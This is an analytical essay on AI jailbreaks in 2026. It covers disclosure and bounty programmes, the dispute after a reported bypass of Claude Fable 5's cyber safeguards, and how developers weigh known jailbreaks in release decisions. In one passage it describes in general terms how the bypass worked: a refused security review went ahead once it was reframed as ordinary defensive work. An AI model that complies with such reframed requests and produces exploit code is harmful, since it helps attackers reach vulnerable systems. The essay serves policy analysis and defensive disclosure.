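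OpenAI states that it mitigated everything its private red-teaming firms had found in GPT-5.6. It is more cautious about UK AISI's findings, saying that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" reported. UK AISI, which had broken the safeguards in every round, expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

That pattern suggests that OpenAI was blocking individual methods more successfully than whole classes of them. But each round of fixes may have closed off a class, and UK AISI may then have found a different one. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to tell which happened. It treats fixing jailbreaks as continuous maintenance, with a rapid response team and continued testing after release, because it thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model.

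### Who is able to check a fix?

To check a fix, a person needs to know the attack and have access to the updated system. For the public to benefit, that person must also be free to report the result. Whoever found the jailbreak can often retest it on the public product but may have signed an agreement not to discuss it. Other researchers may be free to speak, but they don't know the method, which is unpublished because releasing it would be dangerous.

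Government institutes are an obvious choice to check fixes, but their access depends on the developers. In September, Kelly relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. UK AISI evidently kept some access to OpenAI's models. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests the institute ran before that model's release, and it then published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) in December.

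However, UK AISI switched off the cyber classifiers for the first set of tests and the cyber safeguards for the second, because it wanted to see what the models themselves would do. So neither set of results can show whether OpenAI has fixed a jailbreak.

In the United States, CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the new classifier. Anthropic has also promised to share with the government the safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks, so that officials can have them independently tested. GPT-5.5 lacked this sort of check. Such checks would help the public more if the government also published its results.

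### How do outsiders report jailbreaks?

Many people who find jailbreaks don't work for a government institute or a contracted testing firm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that these people have no good way to report what they find. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Both might benefit from the changes they propose, but they also know the existing reporting channels first-hand.

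They complain that many developers offer no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let users flag a bad response but not explain the method behind it.

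Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has offered a form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to safely report a CBRN jailbreak. But Anthropic doesn't explain on the page what happens to a report or whether its sender may publish anything. Researchers may also not know about such forms, since Longpre and colleagues found that many were unaware of Anthropic's and OpenAI's channels.

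The paid programmes have clearer terms, but they restrict what people can say:

| Programme | Who can submit | Does it pay? | Can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes, up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes | No, a non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
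| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | No | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |

The terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* let participants reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but very little else. A participant who discovered that a supposedly fixed jailbreak still worked would need Anthropic's permission to tell anyone outside the programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that it is also unclear whether participants in these bounties may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

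They also object to developers grading the severity of jailbreaks in their own products. Anthropic awards its biology bounties using an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion". Even FAR.AI, which has contacts at many developers, finds that developers dispute how severe a jailbreak is and set their own deadlines for fixing it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some developers ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, because a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. The motive is plausible, but they don't identify a report that a developer ignored for this reason. Reports could also go unanswered because a safety team is overworked.

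### Why do developers want secrecy?

The best reason for secrecy is that anyone can copy a published jailbreak and use it until the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and warn against posting powerful jailbreaks on social media. Even after a fix, an attacker could use the details to look for a variant that still works. That risk makes Anthropic's ban on discussing resolved jailbreaks more reasonable, at least for the full prompts.

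It is much harder to justify a ban on saying that a universal jailbreak existed for two months and has now stopped working. That information would be useful to customers and governments and would give an attacker little help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose non-disclosure agreements that cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers.

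Anthropic allows much less time for secrecy when it reports flaws in other people's software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), from November, cuts the usual 90-day wait before disclosure to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Biological jailbreaks are harder to fix completely and their output can itself be dangerous, which are good reasons to treat them differently. But an indefinite non-disclosure agreement removes the pressure that a deadline puts on a company to fix the problem.

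Google doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

I think Google is probably right that no quick patch will end jailbreaks, given how often UK AISI has found new ones. But that isn't a good reason to refuse reports. A developer that hears about a method can block it while the long-term work continues, and collected reports would presumably help that work too.

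### Would the proposed remedies work?

Anthropic's cyber programme is the simplest improvement, and other developers could copy it quickly. A participant can retest a jailbreak after the fix, tell other affected companies and eventually publish the result. But when Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote, the programme covered only Fable 5 and paid nothing. Anthropic has warned that without well-paid reporting channels, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market instead of reporting it.

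Barton-Cooper and Gleave's larger proposal is for a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would take reports all year and grade them against a common standard. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, under an embargo (an agreed period of silence) to allow time for a fix. Later it would pay the finder a bounty funded by the developers, help the finder publish, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

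A clearinghouse would be especially useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. But somebody would have to decide when a jailbreak counted as fixed. If the developers decided, they would be grading their own work, which would make the statistics on repair times less trustworthy. The clearinghouse could avoid this by withholding some variants of each jailbreak from developers, as Transluce may do, and using them to test the fixes itself. It would also need excellent security, because a collection of working jailbreaks would be a target for theft.

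FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, already provides part of such a system. This open-source tool has six required questions and produces one report that can go to several developers, government agencies and incident databases. Reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

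One of the tool's routes sends reports to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists there will review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish a note about the flaw and give it a CVE ID, the standard reference number for a software vulnerability.

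CERT/CC's experience with reluctant companies and shared flaws should apply well to jailbreaks. Its reference numbers may suit them less well, because a jailbreak's success rate can change whenever a developer adjusts a classifier. FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched in July, and it delivered reports to only a few organisations. Developers can choose whether to engage with it, so a report may reach the right company without leading to a fix.

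The US government is setting up its own clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities under an executive order from June 2026. Anthropic has pledged to take part, and Carnegie Mellon sees FLARE-AI as a possible part of the reporting process. It isn't clear to what extent the government's clearinghouse will handle jailbreaks as well as ordinary software flaws.

### What has changed since August 2026?

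Some parts of the proposals have since appeared, such as the industry-run jailbreak rating that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November.

Transluce's policy, published about three weeks after Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay, is closer to what they wanted. Transluce treats universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities and tells the developer first. For publicly available systems, it will generally go public within 60 days, unless both sides agree to a longer period and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

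Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability requires that a specific, feasible fix exists, so the policy's 60-day limit may not apply to a jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix. When a developer gives Transluce privileged access under a non-disclosure agreement, that agreement can override the policy. The testers with the best access may therefore be unable to tell the public whether a fix worked.

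## Why did one reported jailbreak take Claude Fable 5 offline?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and switched it off for every customer on June 12, after the US government restricted who could use it. The government acted because Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of the model's cyber safeguards. Very few outsiders read the researchers' report during the dispute, and the government and Anthropic described the finding very differently.

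### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to a small group of trusted defenders the day Fable 5 launched. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Fable 5's safeguards had to restrict powerful capabilities. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on those safeguards in the month before launch.

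Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers, including the US government and UK AISI, had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, reports, from the model's documentation, that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. Both accounts can be right if UK AISI's method worked only on a limited range of requests.

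Officials already distrusted the company. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a couple of weeks earlier, the White House had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation it linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off that access without being threatened. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were therefore already considering controls when Amazon warned them.

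Herrera and Nolan's sources say Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass first. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with the White House about something else, and officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models. Amazon's reason for running the test is unclear. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

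The government and Anthropic give different accounts of June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and wouldn't describe the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused. Some of the disagreement may be about interpretation, since a company that disputes a finding and asks for evidence can sound uncooperative to officials who want it to act immediately.

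The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence. Without a licence, Anthropic could no longer give any foreign national access to either model, including its own employees in the United States. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

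The Commerce Department seems to have intended the letter to take the models offline. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei phoned the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that night after realising it would have that effect, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### What did Amazon's researchers get the model to do?

The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion, so she isn't neutral, though she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but complied when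 the researchers presented the job as ordinary defensive work. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. But a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and Kahn (2026) points out in Fortune that an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses.

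Anthropic's description became more serious. On June 12 the company wrote that the technique had identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On June 30 it added that, in one case, Fable 5 had produced code showing how a flaw could be exploited. The code may have been one of the test scripts Moussouris described, since the simplest way to test a fix is often to try the attack it should stop. Even if it was, code that demonstrates an exploit is more useful to attackers than a list of flaws.

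Anthropic also tested other models and reported that less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It said every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a financial interest in these findings, because a valuable product was offline when it ran the tests. It didn't publish how many attempts each model needed or how much guidance each received.

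Kahn describes an open letter in which about 100 security professionals supported Anthropic's general point, writing that other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi, could similarly review code for flaws. However, Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence about what other models can do than about what the researchers found.

Even if Anthropic's comparison is accurate, it doesn't show how far the technique could have gone. Known and planted flaws are useful for checking whether a model complies, because the researchers already know the right answers, but they are much less useful for finding the limits of what it will do. The technique might also work on harder flaws, and finding out would require testing it on flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such abilities, but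 doesn't describe a test of this kind.

### Why did the government act?

Officials believed the bypass might expose much more than a few known flaws. One told Axios that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* makes the strongest claim, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that "opened the full cyber abilities" of Mythos, the more advanced model. If so, anyone who knew the method could have used Fable 5 almost as if it were Mythos.

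Neither Moussouris's description nor Anthropic's supports a claim that strong. But a senior White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, a website summarising Politico's reporting, and a US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests. Neither account explains what the tests measured. Verifying that the bypass worked would be much easier than showing that it unlocked abilities unique to Mythos.

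In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Albergotti's source gave a related reason, saying that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group or how it had gained access, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was correct, it was a reason to restrict Mythos even if Amazon's bypass was not serious.

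An official told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Officials didn't see rival models as comparable threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. GPT-5.5 could find the flaws in Amazon's report, but on this view the danger was what a jailbroken Fable 5 might find next. If the government waited for proof of that danger, the proof could be an attack on a bank or a power company.

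Anthropic's reaction also seems to have mattered. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if the company had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. A senior official used the word "recklessness" in comments to Fox Business. But a week later, President Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

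Some critics suspected another motive. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and Senator Mark Warner pointed to the administration's open hostility to the company, according to CyberScoop. Sacks denied that the earlier dispute had played any part.

### The safety margin and three kinds of jailbreak

Anthropic's defence depends on where it had set Fable 5's classifiers to start blocking cyber requests, which range from plainly harmless to plainly dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as well as the ambiguous and dangerous ones. Those probably harmless requests make up the **safety margin**, which Anthropic enlarged for Fable 5.

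A cautious bookshop might similarly stop its chatbot from discussing the murder weapon or the detective's methods, in case these gave away the murderer. A customer who got the chatbot to describe the weapon would have bypassed a safeguard without learning who the murderer was.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three classes by how far they go past the boundary. The last column shows what each class would mean for Amazon's finding.

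| Class | What it unlocks | What Amazon's technique would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests in the safety margin, and sometimes ambiguous ones | Find flaws that weaker models also find |
| Narrow harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | Produce useful attack code, but little else |
| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours | Open most of Mythos's cyber abilities |

Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor. For the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, that rating fits Anthropic's published rules, which treat finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk.

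The exploit code is harder to classify, because Anthropic treats exploit development as high-risk. If the technique had reliably produced exploits for many flaws, it would have been at least a narrow harmful jailbreak. A single demonstration, which weaker models could reproduce, is a much smaller problem, so "minor" is a defensible label. But Anthropic understates the finding by saying the technique involved only routine defensive work.

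The officials' account, by contrast, describes something close to a universal jailbreak. Part of the confusion may come from using "jailbreak" for such different things. When SecurityWeek asked about an unrelated claim that June, an Anthropic spokesperson said a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Amazon's researchers might not have found a jailbreak by that definition, though they had found a minor one by the definition Anthropic used on June 30.

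A wide safety margin also creates more opportunities for reports like Amazon's. Anthropic says GPT-5.5 could find the flaws without any bypass, so nobody would have reported its answer as a jailbreak. Fable 5 blocked the direct request, so a similar answer from it was evidence that a safeguard had failed. If governments withdraw models over failures in the safety margin, developers will have a reason to make their margins smaller.

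### How did Fable 5 come back?

Senior technical staff from Anthropic had reached Washington by June 14 and met Commerce officials the next day. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks were at an impasse by June 16. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to prove it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning its changes. CAISI and the NSA told the company the changes weren't good enough, and it made more.

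Anthropic doesn't mention this rejection in its account. It writes that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap that officials want closed.

On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

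Claude Fable 5 came back online with the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the remaining cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker. It hasn't published the number of tests or said how different the test prompts were from Amazon's. An attacker who kept trying might eventually get past the classifier, although the answer might be useless and the failed attempts might draw attention to the account.

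The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this drawback but doesn't quantify it, so outsiders can't compare it with the benefit. The system sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead and notifies the user.

That fallback makes the fix look rather odd, because Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same flaws and reproduce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, blocking those answers on Fable 5 does little to hinder an attacker. The classifier is more valuable if the technique could also have led Fable 5 to flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss, which is close to what the government feared.

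Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Her first prediction looks too pessimistic, at least for the specific technique, but Anthropic's admission about harmless requests supports the second. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* argues that the burden falls on organisations that will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can turn to foreign and open-weight models. It doesn't measure how much the classifier slows defenders down. Anthropic promised to reduce the false positives, and has since done so in another area, updating Fable 5's biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests.

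### Facts, severity or who decides?

In a June 26 analysis, published while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS argued that the severity of the jailbreak remained unresolved because the government had no established process for assessing one. CNAS wanted CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported attack, try variations, test it on other companies' models and then match the response to the risk. These tests could have shown whether Amazon's technique did anything on Fable 5 that it couldn't do on other models.

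CNAS would grade a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it unlocks, whether it works in long agentic tasks, how dangerous the output is and how many people can obtain the method. Anthropic's later severity scale uses similar criteria. Amazon's technique became riskier by the last criterion within days, because Moussouris and the press had described it publicly by June 15. Anthropic therefore had a stronger reason to block it before the relaunch than on June 12, even if the output was no more dangerous.

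Anthropic and the government disagreed about facts, mainly whether the bypass reached Mythos-level abilities and whether Anthropic had refused to fix it. The public evidence favours Anthropic on the first question, but nearly all of it comes from the company or an expert it chose, and the government hasn't published its tests. The two sides also judged severity differently. Anthropic looked at what the model had produced, while officials worried about what a hostile intelligence service might get it to produce. Shared tests could have narrowed both disagreements.

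More fundamentally, officials and Anthropic disagreed over who should decide while the evidence was incomplete. Officials expected Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model first and argue later. Anthropic thought a narrow jailbreak wasn't grounds for a recall, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

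The government's legal authority was uncertain too. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access, which is how people normally use these models. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". In a June 18 letter, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for the factual basis of its military intelligence concern (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

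Anthropic eventually made changes that the government accepted, but still described the jailbreak as minor. The talks got the model back online without an agreement on how dangerous Amazon's finding had been.

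## What should a successful jailbreak change in a release decision?

Suppose that a week before launch, a tester gets the bookshop's chatbot to give away every ending. The shop could postpone the launch, stop the chatbot from discussing plots, or send questions about plots to an older chatbot that knows fewer novels. It could also limit access to customers it knows, start with a small group, or launch on time and keep testing. AI developers have the same options and often combine several.

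### What can a developer do short of cancelling a release?

Delaying a release makes sense when the developer knows how to fix the problem, or has fixed it but not retested the model. The delay achieves little unless the developer can extend it if the results at the end are bad. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic delayed its next leading model by six weeks to develop new protections. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The aim was broader than fixing one jailbreak, since Anthropic wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

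Wider blocking works best against a jailbreak that makes a dangerous request look borderline, because the developer can block borderline requests too. It does much less against a method that makes requests look entirely innocent. OpenAI chose wide blocking for GPT-5.6 and plans to relax the blocking as the company learns from real use.

Sending blocked requests to a weaker model makes broad blocking more acceptable to legitimate users, who still get an answer. It can't stop jailbreaks that the classifiers miss, because the system doesn't reroute those requests. It also protects people only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability, and it was doubtful that Opus 4.8 lacked it when Anthropic sent Fable 5's blocked requests there.

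If a jailbreak unlocks serious abilities and the developer can't reliably block it, the natural response is to limit access to vetted users. This works better if the company withholds the model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, than if it also gives the public the same model behind safeguards that a jailbreak could defeat. Vetted accounts also become worth stealing, which is presumably why OpenAI requires individuals in its cyber programme to turn on extra account security or lose access to its most capable cyber models.

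A staged release helps when testers have found a weakness but can't tell how much it will matter in practice. Nearly 200 early-access partners used GPT-5.5 before its launch. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company skip its full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if internal reviewers accept the risk. But trusted partners rarely attack the safeguards, so a first month with few reported problems is better evidence that the safeguards rarely block requests wrongly than that they resist jailbreaks.

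Continued testing makes sense when, as with GPT-5.6, the developer has blocked the reported methods and the testers expect to find more. Automation makes this testing easier. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal method that finds biological jailbreaks at least as well as all the company's bounty participants combined. Anthropic declared the goal met in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September.

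CNAS similarly recommends that governments match their response to a jailbreak's severity, from a patch, to broader repairs and identity checks, to cutting off public access. It also suggests that if a jailbreak enables more people to carry out cyberattacks, the government can help secure the likely targets.

### How did OpenAI decide to release GPT-5.5?

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" capability level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI does not release such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal leaders, reviews the safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend a release, more testing or stronger protections, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

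The group found that GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards met this test. OpenAI published that finding in the same system card as UK AISI's universal jailbreak. In the card, OpenAI argues that the safeguards form several layers, restrict the kinds of help most likely to benefit attackers, and still let vetted defenders get that help. OpenAI describes its basic strategy as "disrupting and adding friction for threat actors" while speeding up defenders. Safeguards can still add friction even if experts can develop a jailbreak in six hours.

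The group relied on an internal version of the report, and the public version leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge the decision. OpenAI doesn't say how likely a severe attack would have to be for the safeguards to count as failing, or what result would have led the group to recommend a delay.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether the group assumed UK AISI's jailbreak still worked. If the group assumed the updates had stopped it, the decision relied on a fix that UK AISI couldn't verify. If the group assumed the jailbreak still worked, it must have thought account bans and obstacles outside the model would be enough, and OpenAI should explain why.

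The model's own refusals had also become slightly weaker by one measure. On difficult cyber test cases from real traffic, GPT-5.5 followed OpenAI's policy 92.8% of the time, compared with 96.4% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI had been trying to reduce unnecessary refusals, which may explain the drop, but it left more for the other layers to catch.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework's second version, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" to meet the High standard. With GPT-5.5, for example, outsiders can't tell whether the jailbreak nearly changed the release decision or made no difference.

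OpenAI gave a fuller argument when it released GPT-5.6. The three cyber disasters that most concern it are an attack on industrial control systems, a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banks. OpenAI says the groups that might attempt these lack some of the skills, staff, hardware and money they would need, and that the model's new abilities don't necessarily make up for what they lack. It also says GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access gives defenders a chance to fix them before attackers catch up.

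The argument about obstacles applies directly to jailbreaks, because those obstacles limit how much a jailbroken model can add. The argument about defenders is less relevant than it seems, because OpenAI already reserves the most sensitive cyber abilities for vetted users, and ordinary defenders benefit from what the model does with its safeguards working. That benefit is a good reason to avoid a long delay, but not to release a model with a jailbreak that OpenAI could fix during a short one.

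### How robust do Anthropic and Google DeepMind say safeguards must be?

Both companies rely on written arguments that the remaining risk is acceptable, and neither sets a pass mark, such as a minimum number of hours that safeguards must withstand attack. But the companies cover different dangers and make different promises.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was last revised in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on December 2. Its lowest weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, and measures such as red-teaming and bug bounties.

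The policy also recommends, as an industry-wide standard, that developers make a strong case that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". A developer could still meet this standard if a jailbreak worked only occasionally or if the developer soon blocked it. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic had similarly interpreted robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse" a model to mean placing significant obstacles on the most likely routes to a weapon.

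A higher threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. For these models, Anthropic recommends protections that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to jailbreak reliably. Anthropic itself promises only to cover a wider range of uses with protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold.

Anthropic explains this gap by arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The current version commits it to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

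Another weakness of promising to match an old set of classifiers is that attackers have improved since 2025. A defence as good as the original would probably be broken sooner today, so Anthropic could keep its promise while its users became less protected.

The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. If UK AISI found a universal cyber jailbreak in a Claude model, that would not mean Anthropic had broken any of its specific robustness rules. Anthropic's usage rules and draft severity scale do cover cyber misuse, but the rules only govern what users may do, and the scale only rates how serious a jailbreak is.

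Under Google DeepMind's policy, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Before releasing such a model, the company requires a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and approval from an internal governance body. The assessment can consider how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, how widely the company will release the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models.

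Google DeepMind judges whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with a world without generative AI. But when deciding whether to release the model, it can also consider whether other public models are just as capable and less well protected. It may therefore decide that releasing a dangerous model is acceptable because a rival's model is equally dangerous.

Anthropic allows similar reasoning but requires more approval for it. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

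*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company's framework for relying on "internal judgment with limited external accountability". The same criticism applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, where company leaders also make the final decision.

### Four standards applied to GPT-5.5

The strictest standard would forbid a release while a known universal jailbreak works. Its main advantage is that nobody has to estimate how much harm the jailbreak might cause. An outside tester can rerun the jailbreak to check whether it still works, and the developer has a financial reason to fix the vulnerability quickly.

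However, the rule can penalize developers for testing well. A company that hired weak testers could release its model immediately, while one that invited UK AISI would probably have to wait. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum amount of expert testing. The rule would still let a developer release a model after blocking one exact method but not its close variants.

The version of GPT-5.5 that UK AISI attacked fails this test. The launch version might pass, but OpenAI hasn't published evidence that it would. If the developer has to prove that a known jailbreak no longer works, OpenAI should have waited for a retest. The wait might have been short, since replaying a finished jailbreak should take much less than the six hours it took to develop. However, OpenAI hasn't said how hard the configuration problem was to solve.

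A more permissive standard would allow a release if finding a jailbreak takes effort that outweighs the harm it would enable. Developers could release a model that experts can break, since experts can break nearly every model, but they would need the strongest safeguards where the possible harm is greatest.

It is very hard to calculate whether a jailbreak's expected harm exceeds the cost of finding it. Suppose UK AISI's six hours were the work of one expert charging $200 an hour, for a total of $1,200. If a bank intrusion caused $5 billion of damage, the expected harm would exceed that cost once the jailbreak raised the probability of an intrusion by about one in four million. If an attacker without inside information needed a hundred times as much work, the threshold would be about one in 40,000. No one can measure probabilities that small with much confidence.

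Comparing an attack's cost with its harm can also mislead, because attackers care about what they will gain. A thief might not pay $120,000 for a method that would earn $50,000, even if the victims would lose millions. A terrorist might pay that much without expecting any profit, and a hundred criminals could split the cost. The version of GPT-5.5 that UK AISI attacked probably fails this standard, but someone could reasonably disagree if they thought the jailbreak added almost nothing to the chance of a disaster.

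A third approach is to allow a release if the model adds little to the risk from tools attackers can already get. The best argument for it is that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can switch to an equally capable one, while legitimate users lose a useful tool. The danger is that small increases add up. If ten successive releases each raised the total risk by 5%, each might pass, but together they would raise it by 63%.

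The release decision for GPT-5.5 depends on which other models count as available to attackers. A jailbreak that preserved its abilities would give attackers much stronger cyber capabilities than they can get from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The gap might be much smaller if the comparison included closed models that attackers could jailbreak, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, which UK AISI had already jailbroken in February. But counting that model would let OpenAI use an earlier failure of its safeguards to excuse a new one.

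FAR.AI's Minimal Standard requires much less than any of these. Timm and colleagues say a model should resist common jailbreak techniques, and combinations of them, in the misuse areas their leaderboard covers. Several developers already use suitable defences and have described them publicly. Attacks that a cheap automated search can find should also be easy to patch, so a company whose model fails could have prevented the failure.

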